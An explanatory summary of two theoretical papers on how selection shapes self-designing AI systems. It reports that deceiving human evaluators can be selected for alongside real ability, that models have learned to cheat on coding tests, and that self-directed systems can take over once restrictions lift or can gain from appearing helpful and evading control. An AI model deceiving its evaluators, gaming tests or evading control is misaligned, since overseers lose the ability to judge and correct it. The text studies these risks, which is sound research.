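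In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which ones receive computing power. Harris proves that such systems need not become better at winning computing power. They do reach the highest possible level if there is an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies. If deceiving the human evaluators adds to what a system can win through real ability, selection favours both. For example, a system with 7 points for ability and 3 for deception beats one with 8 and 1.

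Harris suggests basing the decision on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove one opportunity for deception, but would help only if the systems could not cheat on the tasks, as models have learned to do with coding tests.

Good behaviour can also disappear after people have successfully selected for it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models helpful systems, which spend some of their resources on people, and self-directed ones, which spend everything on copying themselves. Restrictions on self-directed systems can make helpfulness common. If people then lift the restrictions without rewarding helpfulness in some other way, the self-directed systems copy themselves faster than the helpful ones and gradually take over. Very strong penalties can also backfire when people judge the systems imperfectly, because appearing helpful or evading control may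 then benefit a system more than being helpful.
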